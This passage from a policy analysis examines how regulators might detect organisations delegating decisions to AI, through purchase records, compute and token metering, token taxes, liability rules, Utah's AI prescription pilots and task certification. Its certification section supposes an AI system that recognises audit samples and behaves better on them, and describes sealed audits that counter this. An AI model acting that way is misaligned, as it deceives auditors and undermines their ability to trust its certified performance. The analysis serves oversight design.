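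Public records often contain little more, because the agency itself may never have received the information. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 American agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as which data a system used to produce its output.

### New York City's list of its own tools

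For *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside the conventional procurement process. Interviews with a few officials cannot establish how common this is, but they show that a list of formal contracts will be incomplete even where nobody is hiding anything.

New York City has had trouble compiling such a list. In 2023 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's AI governance between January 2019 and November 2022, using a sample of agencies that included the police and the departments of education and buildings. Agencies had to report certain kinds of AI use every year, but no rules governed the use itself. The Comptroller's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had carried out each of the three earlier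 recommendations only in part. As of April it was still developing its process for assessing risk and had not completed requirements for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

The city still has no complete inventory and depends on agencies to report their own tools. It replied that its March report had documented a record number of them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A record could mean that agencies use more AI or that they report it better, and nobody can tell which without an independent count. The city could base such a count on its own payment records, by searching them for AI vendors and asking every agency that had paid one but reported nothing to explain why. This would miss free tools, but it would not depend on agencies to disclose what they use. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability,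 which the city was supposed to create by June, could do this work. City Hall said in the summer that the budget included six positions for it.

### How AI use stays out of the records

Most employees in the global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG said they used free AI tools, which leave no invoice. A personal subscription is charged to the employee's own credit card. The employer may not know about either, so a missing purchase record usually has an innocent explanation. It looks more like gaming if managers refuse to buy AI while setting targets that nobody could meet without it.

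Software that an organisation already owns can acquire AI features through an update. Suppose the insurer bought its claims software in 2019, and this year's version adds a "suggested decision" box at no extra charge. The physicians' work changes, but the contract and invoice stay the same. OMB advises agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features, but its memo exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, if they are widely available to the public and have substantial purposes besides AI. The exemption is sensible because agencies would otherwise have to review every spelling checker. But as assistants in ordinary office software improve, a caseworker could use one to draft a refusal of benefits. ExecutiveGov's *OMB Issues Memo to Increase Commercial Procurement Across Federal Agencies* reports that OMB has since told agencies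 to favour commercial products, so they may also buy more of the kind the memo exempts.

Splitting a purchase is more often deliberate. If a city reviews AI purchases above $25,000, a department that wants 200 licences at $300 each could avoid review by placing three orders for $20,000 instead of one for $60,000. However, three offices that independently decided to try the same product would leave identical paperwork. An auditor can add up each vendor's orders over a year and check whether unusually many fall just below the limit. A rule that applies the limit to a vendor's total sales to the city would remove the advantage of splitting.

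Contractors' own use of AI is the largest gap. M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract does not call for it. This exempts a consultant who edits a memo with a chatbot, but it might also exempt a firm that has AI decide the applications an agency hired it to decide. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring disclosure in such cases. GSA's March draft would have required disclosure. The June draft exempts AI that is "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase and does not define "incidental".

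A city's purchase records can miss AI use even when no one is evading the rules, as New York's building inspections show. Owners of buildings over six storeys must hire inspectors to examine the facades every five years. According to The Forum, the 2023 audit found that the city let these inspectors use AI to look for defects, in addition to any required hands-on inspection, and did not require them to report it. Because the owners hire the inspectors, the city's own purchase records would not show that use.

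The price of outsourced work can reveal what the contract omits. Suppose the insurer pays an outside firm $3 a claim for "physician review." At the earlier figure of $25 for ten minutes of a physician's time, $3 buys 72 seconds. The invoice doesn't mention AI, but the price shows that physicians cannot be studying most of the files. The firm could answer that most claims are routine, and the investigator would then have to look at the hard ones.

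Evasion is also harder at scale. The insurer could hardly produce a million drafts a year by having physicians paste files into free chatbots, so it needs a vendor or its own computers, which leave hardware or cloud bills. A physician who pastes in only her 20 hardest claims each day needs neither. Purchase records are therefore more useful for finding organisations that delegate in bulk than individuals who delegate the decisions that need the most judgement.

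### What contract terms can do for real authority

A vendor contract can supply information and part of the power to refuse, two of the four things that real authority requires. An audit trail lets an official see how the system reached its output, and an override function lets her reject it. The contract can also secure tools for testing officials, such as records of exact approval times, a setting that hides drafts, and a way to plant errors. An agency can get these much more easily before signing than after it depends on the system.

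The buyer determines whether officials have the time and competence to read the files, and a vendor has no reason to complain if an agency employs too few of them. An agency that runs the system itself would also have to enforce the contract, so the terms protect the agency from the vendor but do little to protect the public from the agency's own delegation to AI.

An exit clause has a similar limit because it preserves only a choice between vendors. An agency that can export its data can replace a bad AI system with a better one. But if it has cut its reviewers from 83 to ten, it can't go back to human decisions until it has hired and trained 73 people. To keep that option open, the agency has to keep some reviewers in practice.

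Buyers also have to ask for good terms and then enforce them. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that a 2025 state audit found no terms on reducing bias in a contract for monitoring prisoners' phone calls. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had spent $100 million on its MyCity online services system and supervised the contracts poorly. If a city cannot properly supervise a project that large, it is unlikely to read the override logs of a small one.

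### Why private firms are harder to reach

The insurer does not have to publish tenders or answer open-records requests. A regulator with the legal power to inspect its books could obtain the same contracts and invoices, but would need a reason to look. The insurer has no motive to demand terms that would expose its delegation. It will negotiate over price and accuracy, and may prefer a system that does not record how long each file stayed open.

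A government can use purchasing to set terms for such a firm when it is the firm's customer. Suppose a state hires the insurer to handle claims for its employees' health plan, and these make up 200,000 of the insurer's million claims. The contract can then set terms for the insurer's physicians as well as its software. The state could require ten minutes of review for each refusal and use logs and planted errors to check that the reviews are done. If the insurer refuses 10% of these claims, the 20,000 reviews a year would occupy fewer than two full-time physicians and cost about $500,000, or $2.50 for each of the state's claims. The state could afford that, and it could hire another insurer if this one cheated.

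The other 800,000 claims would stay as they were. The insurer could move its most careful physicians to the state's claims and leave the rest with less attention than before. The insurer's other customers would benefit mainly if the vendor built the logs and override functions into its standard product and the insurer chose to switch them on.

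## Compute usage

An insurer can avoid AI vendors and their invoices by running an open-weight model itself, but it still needs computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that make compute attractive to regulators: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies supply it. Compute is detectable partly because a large data centre can draw as much electricity as a town. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell chips or can close a customer's account, whereas nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. It is quantifiable because engineers can count chips and operations. Nvidia designs most of the specialised AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

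### Training thresholds

Most laws that regulate AI by compute use training compute as a sign of how powerful a model is. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

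Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for such limits in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. A developer that stays under the limit by training with less compute usually gets a weaker model, so gaming the proxy also lowers the capability it stands for. Heim and Koessler want to use thresholds only as a first filter, and to test each model to decide which safeguards it needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when a threshold only triggers registration, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork for a company.

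*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker's 2024 objection that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She expected fixed compute thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked how thresholds can serve as a filter.

Her warning about fixed numbers has held up well. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which might make it comparable to models above California's limit. The EU's limit also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028,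 and 81 above 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher limit. By April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the limit within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

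A larger change is that models now gain ability from the compute they use while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could match one above it if users let it work longer. The gain has limits, since an older model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. Lawmakers could include inference in the threshold, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But the same model would then fall above or below the threshold depending on how long each user let it run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful for screening models but are not enough on their own.

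None of these thresholds would help a regulator find delegation. If the hypothetical insurer uses a model above the threshold, the regulator knows the model exists and who built it, but not that an insurer uses it to settle claims. If the insurer uses a smaller model, the developer may not have to report anything. Inference compute is more closely tied to delegation, because the insurer uses some of it for every claim.

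### The insurer's footprint

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. Suppose each claim takes 5,000 tokens, of which 4,000 are the patient's file and 1,000 are the draft decision. One million claims then take 5 billion tokens a year. For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and many models use only some of them for any one token.) With 50 billion active parameters, the insurer needs

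2 × (50 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10²⁰ operations a year.

Processing the year's claims would take 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 1/200,000 of 10²⁶. One accelerator sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so it could finish in about 18 days.

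The assumptions could be wrong by a lot without changing the conclusion. If the model had ten times as many active parameters and used ten times as many reasoning tokens per claim, the total would be 5 × 10²², still only 1/2,000 of 10²⁶. About 16 accelerators could do that work in a year. The insurer might need several chips to hold a large model in memory, but they would be idle most of the time.

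The insurer's total is also tiny compared with the market. *Taxing the Machine*, by the newsletter writer ranbeer, relays an estimate that AI providers' public interfaces handled about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. At that rate, all customers together would use the insurer's annual total about every nine seconds. It also reports that thousands of organisations had passed 10 billion tokens, twice what the insurer uses in a year. These figures are second-hand, but even if they are ten times too high, a reporting limit low enough to catch the insurer would catch many other organisations.

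Inference compute fails Holmstrom's test for the same reason a vendor's invoice does. The AI uses the same amount of compute whether physicians study the files or sign the drafts without reading them.

### What a cloud company can see

A company that rents out computers needs to know how much its customers use so it can bill them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that the largest cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. They propose that these companies also count tokens and report the counts to tax authorities.

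How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. If the insurer sends its requests to a model that the cloud company runs, the cloud company can count the tokens and could in principle read the files, though medical privacy rules and its own contracts restrict this. If the insurer rents accelerators and installs its own model, the cloud company sees chip-hours, data traffic and perhaps how the workload varies over time, which could look much the same for a claims system and a customer-service chatbot.

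Governments can also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Such checks might expose a front company renting thousands of chips. The insurer would pass them easily, because it is a real company with a licence and an ordinary reason to rent a computer.

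### Proposals to tax AI use

A tax needs no limit, so even a small user would pay something. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, cloud computing, tokens, AI revenue and layoffs, among others. Most of these are meant to raise money or make companies pay for the costs they impose on others. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and Ramzanali notes that this revenue would fall if AI replaced workers.

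The most developed American proposal for a token tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the U.S. Congress in August. Large AI companies would pay a percentage of either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever produced the larger sum. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would be 2% and 3% while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. The money would pay for public jobs.

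Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that the double base would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". His concern is reasonable because, as Irwin and colleagues point out, different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also depends on the language. A company could also hide the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* adds that less efficient models use far more tokens for the same task, so the tax would depend on the choice of model rather than the value of the work. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

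Irwin and colleagues think auditors could solve these problems in stages. Cloud companies would first try to verify token counts from outside the model. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, inspectors would look inside the system. They concede the first two methods do not work yet, so for now every audit would need the most intrusive one.

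The Casar bill treats open-weight models differently. The company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). This part of the bill comes closest to taxing delegation, and it also looks the hardest to enforce. The insurer could say that its physicians had retired, or that it had never employed more than ten of them and so had not reduced its workforce costs.

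Economists who favour token taxes would exempt the insurer. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a consumer chatbot, but not AI that businesses use to produce something else. A tax on business inputs can add up at each stage of production and discourage useful investment. For the same reason, they oppose taxing computing hardware for now. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption. The exemption makes sense for a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would leave out most of the delegation that affects other people, because insurers, employers and banks are businesses.

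Other proposals would tax data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in the new Congress, has drafted a tax on their gross revenue without setting a rate, and Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The firm thinks a separate data-centre tax is unlikely to pass but that Congress could add one to a larger bill. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin gives a better chance to proposals that only remove existing tax breaks, one of which could raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Data centres also host films, payrolls and email, so their revenue is an even worse proxy for AI delegation than token use.

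### What a tax would cost the insurer

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the insurer pays 5 cents a claim, or $50,000 a year. A 50% tax, far above any rate in these proposals, would add 2.5 cents a claim, while twenty minutes of a physician's time costs $50.

Some smaller charges have also had public support. The investor Mark Cuban suggested less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to ranbeer. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would willingly pay 10%. The table assumes the AI provider passes the whole tax on to the insurer.

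| Tax | Added cost per claim | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Lockwood's tax on consumers only | None | None |
| Casar's bill at its lowest rate (3% of revenue) | 0.15 cents | $1,500 |
| Cuban's charge, at 50 cents per million tokens | 0.25 cents | $2,500 |
| Weinberg's 10% | 0.5 cents | $5,000 |
| A 50% tax | 2.5 cents | $25,000 |

With the AI, the insurer pays about $3.05 a claim, including 72 seconds of a physician's time. A decision without AI costs $50, so a tax on tokens would have to add almost $47 a claim, about 940 times the price of the tokens, to make the two equally expensive. At that rate, a programmer who used $20 worth of tokens in a day would owe nearly $19,000 in tax.

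Falling prices make the rate still harder to set. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats a claim that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, which would soon make any fixed charge either too heavy to bear or too small to matter. If the price fell from $10 to 5 cents per million tokens, Cuban's charge would rise from 5% of the price to 1,000%. AI companies might be unable to bear that, but the insurer would still pay only a quarter of a cent per claim. The paper favours a tax on AI companies' revenue instead, but a revenue tax of a few per cent would affect the insurer just as little.

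A token tax can also charge more for assistance than for delegation. A physician who studies the file, asks the AI about a guideline, and then challenges its answer might use 25,000 tokens. At a 50% rate, she would pay 12.5 cents in tax, while a colleague who signed the AI's first draft without reading it would pay 2.5 cents.

Revenue from a token tax could still matter for the larger worry that people will lose influence. Irwin and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, and compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. They want governments to pass a token tax before that happens. The tax could pay for public services, but a government that depended on it would have a financial interest in more AI use.

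### Where the tokens go

Data on token use suggests that a meter would mostly measure something other than important decisions. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz covered about 100 trillion tokens. Programming grew from about 11% of the tokens early that year to more than half in the later months. Among open-weight models, about half of the tokens went to role-play, such as interactive stories. OpenRouter's customers include many developers and hobbyists, so the shares would differ elsewhere, and they are a year old. But it makes sense that programming uses so many tokens, because an agent rereads long files, runs tests and tries again, and may do this for hours.

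How much a model has to read and write depends on the length of the task, not on how much a wrong answer could harm someone. An agent might use 1 million tokens to fix the layout of a web page. With the same number, the insurer's AI could draft 200 claim decisions at 5,000 tokens each, and one of those might refuse a patient back surgery. The system could use even fewer tokens if it wrote only "refuse" and a template supplied the letter.

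A regulator could try to correct for this by charging a higher rate for medical or financial decisions. That would require knowing what each request was for. The insurer could describe its requests as summaries, and the AI provider would have to read medical files to check.

### Ways around the meter

The insurer's easiest option is to switch to a smaller model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, and the insurer has a million past drafts a year to use as examples. If the new model had 5 billion active parameters, the insurer's compute would fall by 90%, to 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the AI went on settling the same claims. In the gaming model, γ is close to zero here, because the insurer may even save money by shrinking the reported number. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on operations partly because a more efficient model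 still produces the same number of tokens. But a token tax charged as a percentage of the price also falls when the insurer switches to a cheaper model. If the small model makes more mistakes, the switch leaves claimants worse off without giving physicians any more authority.

When a company runs models on its own hardware, no outside provider meters its use. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. They suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on ways for chips to record their own use. A register could work well for clusters of thousands of accelerators, but to include the insurer, it would have to track single chips, which universities, hospitals and video-game studios also own. It would show that the insurer had a suitable chip, but not whether the insurer used it to draft refusals or to search for fraud.

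The insurer could also use a model in another country. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief relays the objection that taxing American providers would push their customers to foreign ones. Irwin and colleagues answer that governments should tax tokens where the customer is, regardless of where the computer is. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services this way, though the method works best when the foreign seller cooperates. According to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, accepts in a report that Britain would have to ask American and Chinese companies to submit to continuous audits. The institute therefore expects a token tax to need international agreement.

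A company can avoid a per-account limit by splitting its usage across several accounts. If companies had to report accounts that used more than 1 billion tokens a year, the insurer could divide its 5 billion tokens equally among separate accounts for its ten physicians, so that each used 500 million. This would look like good security practice, because separate accounts let a company track who made each request. A provider could add up all the accounts with the same owner, but if the insurer spread its work equally over six providers, each would see only about 830 million tokens. Only a regulator that combined the six providers' reports would find that the company was above the limit.

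### Where metering helps

Evasion gets much harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents that each handle 10 million tokens a day, for a total of 1 trillion. That daily total is 200 times what the insurer uses in a year. If the model has 50 billion active parameters, this takes 10²³ operations a day, or about 11,600 accelerators running day and night at 10¹⁴ operations a second. The company could use fewer accelerators by reusing earlier calculations, but it would still need a large data centre, which a cloud company, a chip seller and an electricity supplier would notice. In a year, the agents would use 3.65 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for training a model.

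A 50% tax would also affect such a company, adding more than $1.8 billion to the $3.65 billion a year it would spend at $10 per million tokens. The company would have a strong reason to ask which agents it needed, though it might keep the ones that decide claims and drop the ones that write long reports.

Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter suits this case better than a tax. A regulator could require any company that uses more than, say, 100 billion tokens a day to explain what its agents decide and who can overrule them. If the agents were only testing software, the company would have filled in an unnecessary form. The insurer would still be far below the threshold, however many patients its decisions affected.

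Metering can also show how AI use changes across a whole economy. AI providers and cloud companies could report total tokens and operations by industry every quarter, without naming customers or inspecting their files. If health insurers' token use rose tenfold in two years while the hours their physicians spent on claims fell by half, officials would have good reason to look for delegation in that industry. They would need to allow for models using more tokens to reason about the same task, which might by itself explain the rise in token use. Providers' data on how independently agents work could help with this. The totals would omit companies that run their own models, so officials would also need chip sales figures to estimate how much AI use was unmetered.

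## Regimes that combine several proxies

Lawmakers often combine several proxies because every proxy misses something. A regulator could learn from usage totals that health insurers were delegating more to AI, but not whether one insurer's physicians had read their files. A blind sample of claims could help answer that, once the regulator knew which insurer to examine.

Combining proxies helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two checks misses half of the insurance claims that no human read. If the checks fail independently, together they miss a quarter. If both rely on the insurer's own log of approval times, a false log defeats both, and the second check adds nothing.

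### How a safety rule can repair uncertain liability

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied firms that do not know how much care a court will demand. Let *L*(*x*) be the probability that a court finds care *x* insufficient after an accident. A firm liable for negligence then minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*(*x*) · *h*,

where *p*(*x*) is again the probability of an accident and *h* the harm. Extra care makes accidents rarer, but the firm gains less from this than society does, because it pays for only some accidents. Extra care also makes a court less likely to blame the firm, which prevents no harm at all. The first effect leads to too little care and the second to too much. When courts are very unpredictable, care hardly changes the verdict, so the first effect wins.

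In the next table, the hypothetical insurer decides how long a physician spends on a difficult claim. Her time costs $2.50 a minute, an error does $10,000 of harm, and every victim sues. Depending on the review time, unpredictable courts find the insurer negligent in 30%, 28% or 26% of errors, while courts that expect roughly ten minutes of review find it negligent in 100%, 50% or 0%.

| Review time | Error rate | Review cost plus harm | Insurer's cost, unpredictable courts | Insurer's cost, courts that expect about ten minutes |
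|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.3% | $142.50 | $51.50 | $142.50 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | $125 | $53 | $75 |
| 20 minutes | 0.9% | $140 | $73.40 | $50 |

Ten minutes is best for society, but the insurer chooses five in the first case and 20 in the second. A ten-minute minimum raises the first choice to ten and leaves the second unchanged. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson conclude that regulation can correct under-deterrence when liability is uncertain, and that a standard used alongside liability should be lower than one used alone.

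### When compliance becomes a defence

A visible rule can also weaken liability. In American negligence law, breaking a safety rule can be enough to establish negligence, while following it is usually only evidence of care. Sometimes compliance gives the defendant much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his claims under state law.

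Shavell warned that if compliance ended liability, no firm would do more than the rule required. The danger is greater when the rule targets a proxy, because a firm can comply without taking care. Suppose an insurer had a complete defence whenever a claim file had been open for ten minutes. If its AI errs on 2% of a million claims a year, and one victim in ten sues and recovers an average of $10,000, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages without the defence. It could avoid those damages by using software that holds each file open for ten minutes.

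If courts give no credit for compliance, that also has a cost, because the insurer in the table's last column pays for 20 minutes of review to be safe in court. Courts could presume that a compliant insurer took care, and drop the presumption when logs or blind samples suggest that its physicians did not judge the claims.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah combines physician review, reporting and liability in a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

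Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state receives monthly figures on the AI's decisions, how often physicians agreed with them, complaints and known harm. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

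Injured patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. Press reports at the launch said the company had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI. The Cicero Institute's model *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require similar insurance for AI to be licensed as a type of healthcare provider.

Under another clause, Utah will not discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. The prescription still carries a human name, but the name means less because the clinician no longer risks her licence. This is more honest than blaming her for a decision she did not make, but it gives her less reason to object.

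In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore questioned about 6.5% of all requests, which suggests they were not simply approving everything. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and Doctronic reported that at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI 97% of the time. Reviewing only the disputes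 can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give a second physician some of the cases on which the first agreed.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied these figures, and the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The 12-month term was due to end in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows. That month, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that physicians still had to approve every renewal.

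Utah has approved three more pilots. One lets an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla can reduce this review only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI misses no case that needed immediate escalation.

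That condition rewards the company for having reviewers who are easily persuaded. Suppose physicians who had not seen the AI's choice would disagree with it for 10% of patients, in which case Nolla would fail. If seeing the choice changes their minds in half of those cases, agreement rises to 95% and Nolla passes. The sample is also small. Even with no missed escalations in 100 patients, the true rate could be about 3%.

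Utah has some protection against this. Two physicians review each early prescription, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) says the state also plans to use third-party evaluators. These evaluators would help most if they judged cases before seeing the AI's answer.

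### An AI-run law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Its software helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder to the small claims court. The client must approve each step, and the software may not propose case law. That ban prevents invented cases, but it also removes the clearest sign that nobody has checked the software's work.

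Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must hold professional indemnity insurance like any other firm. The regulator can see who those solicitors are, what procedures the firm has, and whether clients complain, but not how carefully a solicitor read a particular letter. One of the founders said at the launch that he was checking every output and hoped to check only samples later, much as Utah plans to do.

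The clients' approval adds little expertise, because a shopkeeper who cannot afford an ordinary solicitor is unlikely to spot a legal error. But without delegation, these clients might have no lawyer at all, and the debt might go unpaid.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's senior managers regime holds executives responsible for the part of a business they run. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally voted to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement in 2016.

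TSB relied too heavily on a supplier when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure the supplier was ready for the move. He had the formal authority to demand better evidence, and the regulator could judge from the bank's documents whether he had used that authority.

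In the hypothetical insurer's case, the regime would cover the executive who decided that ten physicians were enough. Staffing and workload are also much easier to observe than a physician's thoughts. The weakness is that executives can partly demonstrate "reasonable steps" through paperwork. An executive could commission reports on human oversight and have a committee approve them, while still leaving the physicians 72 seconds per claim. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to clarify by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI.

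| | Utah pilot | Garfield.Law | Senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator observes | Agreement rates, complaints, reported harm | Named solicitors, procedures, complaints | Assigned responsibilities, records of decisions |
| Who pays for failure | Doctronic and any insurer | The firm and its insurer | The firm, and the manager personally |
| Who can stop the system | The state or Doctronic | The solicitors, the regulator, or the client in a single case | The manager or the regulators |
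| Treatment of delegation | Openly licensed in stages | Openly licensed for a narrow task | Allowed, with a personal penalty for poor control |

Each of the three regimes reserves some decisions for humans or lets a regulator do so, but none prevents delegation in general. The Utah and Garfield regimes license delegation openly, so the company has less reason to hide it.

### Certifying the task

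Some proposals would license delegation based on how often it goes wrong. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a certificate that would cover a fixed version of an AI system and a declared mix of cases. The certificate would set a maximum failure rate, an expiry date and a fallback for when the system has to stop. In one example, the maximum failure rate is 5%, and the system passes if no more than 11 of 400 sampled decisions are wrong.

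The insurer could cheat by declaring an easier mix of cases than it actually handles. Suppose its AI fails on 1% of routine claims and 12% of hard ones. If 40% of claims are hard, the true failure rate is 5.4%. If the insurer declares that only 20% are hard, the expected failure rate in the audit is 3.2%, well below the limit. deVadoss would compare the declared mix with real traffic and fine the insurer for the difference. In simulations of systems that should have failed, a large enough fine cut their chance of being certified from 46% to 0.2%.

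A system might also recognise test cases and behave better on them. The auditor can counter this by drawing the sample from real cases and locking in the selection beforehand without revealing it. In the simulations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% passed 74% of the time if it recognised every test, but 0.2% of the time under this sealed audit.

An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 5% of patients have a rare condition and the AI fails on 15% of their cases but on 2% of all others, it still has a 63% chance of passing an audit of 400 cases. An auditor who sampled patients at random would need about 6,240 cases to certify the smaller group separately.

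All of this assumes that the regulator can see the real traffic and that someone independent can later tell which decisions were wrong. deVadoss concedes that a company that controls that judgement can corrupt the audit. All the evidence comes from simulations. Experts may also disagree about whether a patient needed back surgery, and if they see the AI's reasons first, they may make the same errors.

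deVadoss wants a company that keeps using a system after its certificate has expired to be automatically negligent. The insurer would surely argue the reverse as well, that a valid certificate proves it took care. The fallback is another weak point if it consists of physicians whom the insurer no longer employs.

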